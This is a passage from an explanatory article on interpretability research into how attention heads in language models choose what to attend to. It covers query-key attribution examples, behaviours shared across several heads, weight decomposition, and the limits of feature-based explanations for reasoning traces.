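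The head thus picks out the foreign city mainly by lowering the scores of the others. If it scores each of the four home cities 3 points below the foreign one, softmax gives the foreign city 83% of the attention the five cities receive. Attributing only the bright cell's score would reveal little about this, because the terms that matter most are in the scores of the four dark cells beside it.

On ordinary text, the rule was much less clear. Some of the head's strongest examples did not involve places, and in others all the places were in the same region. Luger and colleagues believe they have isolated only part of what the head does.

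### How a Zambia feature came to be on the word "a"

One puzzling example was a text about a trip to Zambia. The head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in a remark about having had a real laugh, with a weight of 0.87. The tokens alone don't explain this weight, but the largest term in its QK attribution paired an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" with a Zambia feature at "a".

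To test whether the mismatch between the two countries mattered, the researchers replaced Ivory Coast with other places:

| Place that attends to "a" | Attention weight |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast (original) | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries (median) | 0.27 |

They also traced how the Zambia feature had reached "a". The only earlier word in the passage related to Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity. An earlier head attends from "a" to "chikumbuso" and writes Zambia features at "a", and the later head's keys pick up these features.

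The results for Zambia and Lusaka support the explanation, because the weight falls sharply when the attending place matches the feature. But the median for other African countries is less than a third of the original weight, so a mismatch with Zambia can't be the only reason Ivory Coast attended so strongly. Changing the country leaves the Zambia feature in place, so disabling the earlier head or removing the feature at "a" would test more directly whether the attention depends on the feature.

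Brunner and colleagues had shown that positions in BERT accumulate information from other positions. In this example, researchers can identify the information, the word it came from and the head that moved it. So an unimportant word with a bright column in a reasoning trace may hold information about a step the model took much earlier, rather than being a sink.

Luger and colleagues conclude that a head's behaviour on a narrow task rarely matches its behaviour across all kinds of text. Other researchers have named heads in reasoning models, including receiver heads and reasoning-focus heads, mostly from their behaviour on mathematics problems, so the names may describe only what the heads do on such problems.

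### Behaviours spread over several heads

So far, this section has explained heads one at a time, but several heads may share a behaviour. Jermyn and colleagues found evidence of this in 2025 when they trained a substitute attention layer, which they call a multi-token transcoder. It worked less well when each feature could use only one head, and those single-head features linked apparently unrelated tokens much more often.

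To look for features that span layers, the same researchers trained one sparse autoencoder jointly on the value vectors from layers 4 and 10 of an 18-layer model, and compared it with two autoencoders trained on one layer each. At the same accuracy, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features. They took this as significant evidence that some attention features extend across both layers.

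A year later, Luger and colleagues, who include several of the same people, wrote that they suspected such features existed but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". This is compatible with the earlier statement, because a substitute that works better when it combines heads shows only that combining them is an efficient way to describe the layer. The model itself may not divide a behaviour that way. To confirm that it does, researchers would need to find a specific behaviour that makes no sense in any one head and becomes clear only when they view several together.

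In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed the weights, rather than the activations, of a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into many simple pieces, which they trained to add up to the original matrix. Only a few pieces should be necessary for any given text, and removing any combination of the others, even one chosen to do as much damage as possible, should preserve the output. A piece can span more than one attention head.

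Several heads in the second layer attend to recent tokens. One gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token and would normally be called the layer's previous-token head, but Bushnaq and colleagues traced the behaviour in all of these heads to the same two pieces, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix. Both pieces are active on more than 96% of tokens, and they raise attention scores most at short distances.

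When the researchers removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended there strongly. Removing other query pieces had no distinguishable effect. Removing only the interaction between the two pieces from the attention scores also destroyed the pattern. Each head appears to carry different information from those recent tokens, although the evidence for this is weak. So several diagonals in a layer can have the same cause, and disabling the head with the brightest diagonal would leave much of the behaviour intact.

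The same query piece also interacts with a key piece that is active on punctuation, line breaks and some common words. This interaction is stronger at longer distances and draws attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at a range that differs between heads. A single head's plot therefore mixes at least two behaviours, each spread across several heads.

Bushnaq and colleagues avoid calling this "superposition", a term they reserve for layers whose computations outnumber the heads they are spread over. The result also doesn't fully meet Luger and colleagues' request, because the previous-token pattern is easy to recognise in the strongest head alone. But it does show, through an intervention, that a behaviour can extend over several heads in a trained, though very small, language model.

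### The part of a score that features leave unexplained

All of these explanations rely on learned features, which are imperfect. A dictionary of features always leaves some of the model's activity unexplained, and that part can hide the step that matters, as it did with the origin of the "correct answer" features. The feature labels are also human summaries, and a label such as "current token is 1" can be accurate without predicting what happens in the string "1987".

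Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split a head's query-key matching into parts without using a dictionary. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B lists of objects in boxes, such as a hat in box O and jam in box Z, and asked which box held the jam. A model can find the answer by its place in the list or by the word "jam". To isolate the part of the matching that depends on place, they averaged the products of query and key entries over boxes in the right place and subtracted the same average over boxes in other places. A similar comparison isolates the part that depends on the word.

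Place took up two or three dimensions of a head's queries and keys, and the word took up nine or ten. Swapping the place component of the correct box's key with that of another box's key moved some of the attention to the other box. Swapping the word component also moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random components of the same size had almost no effect.

The researchers could then divide each score into a part due to place, a part due to the word and an unexplained remainder. In one example, the place component wrongly favoured one box and the word component wrongly favoured another, mistakes that might go unnoticed in the final attention weights. The remainder shows how incomplete the explanation is. But researchers must know in advance which properties to compare, whereas a dictionary can reveal a feature nobody was looking for, such as the Zambia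 feature.

Some heads may also be too complex to describe with a short list of matching features. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reproduce attention patterns from simple one-to-one matches between query features and key features. About 1,000 features for induction accounted for nearly all of their success, and adding more barely improved the result. Luger and colleagues suspect that certain behaviours, perhaps including that of the answer-selection head, need many dimensions at once, and researchers have little experience describing such high-dimensional objects.

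### Competition between tokens, and long texts

Attention weights are relative, so even a perfect list of features would explain a token's score but not its weight. The largest term in an attribution has no effect if it raises every score in the row equally. A token can also receive most of the attention because the others have low scores, as happened with the foreign city. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the attributions of every cell, including negative ones, but have to search by hand for those that lowered other tokens' scores. Luger and colleagues studied one pair of tokens at a time and would have missed any rule that depends on how the scores of several tokens compare.

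*An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes small artificial models whose heads rank tokens by priority. A head usually gives all its attention to the highest-ranking token present, so its attention to that token also implies that no higher-ranking token is in the text. Each head covers some of the important tokens, and the heads' outputs combine into the right answer. It is unclear whether large language models do the same. If they do, a bright cell in an attention visualisation would carry information about absent tokens as well as the one it marks.

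Reasoning traces make both problems worse, because each head has millions of cells to explain and every token competes with thousands of others. Kamath and colleagues' prompts are only a sentence or a short question, and Luger and colleagues note that researchers have studied long-range heads less than others. Much of this work came from Anthropic. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the company's interpretability team has since turned from fully decomposing models towards research that could help with safety within 18 months.

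Outsiders can do part of this tracing themselves. The released version of HeadVis includes the display but not the option to type in new sentences, an option that was essential for understanding the fourth head. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, lists the pairs of query and key features behind attention in the small model Qwen3-1.7B. But its attributions describe learned substitutes for the model's attention layers, so anyone who finds a mechanism there still has to test it in the original heads.

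For reasoning models, an obvious place to start is the slanted line that Zhang and colleagues found between answers and traces. If the largest terms in the line's attention scores match features for the same words or phrases, the line comes from restating the trace. If they match a feature like "next step of the solution" with features for steps, the heads track the argument in a way that text matching does not explain. Removing those features from the attention scores, as Kamath and colleagues did with "Sally", would then show whether the answer depends on them.
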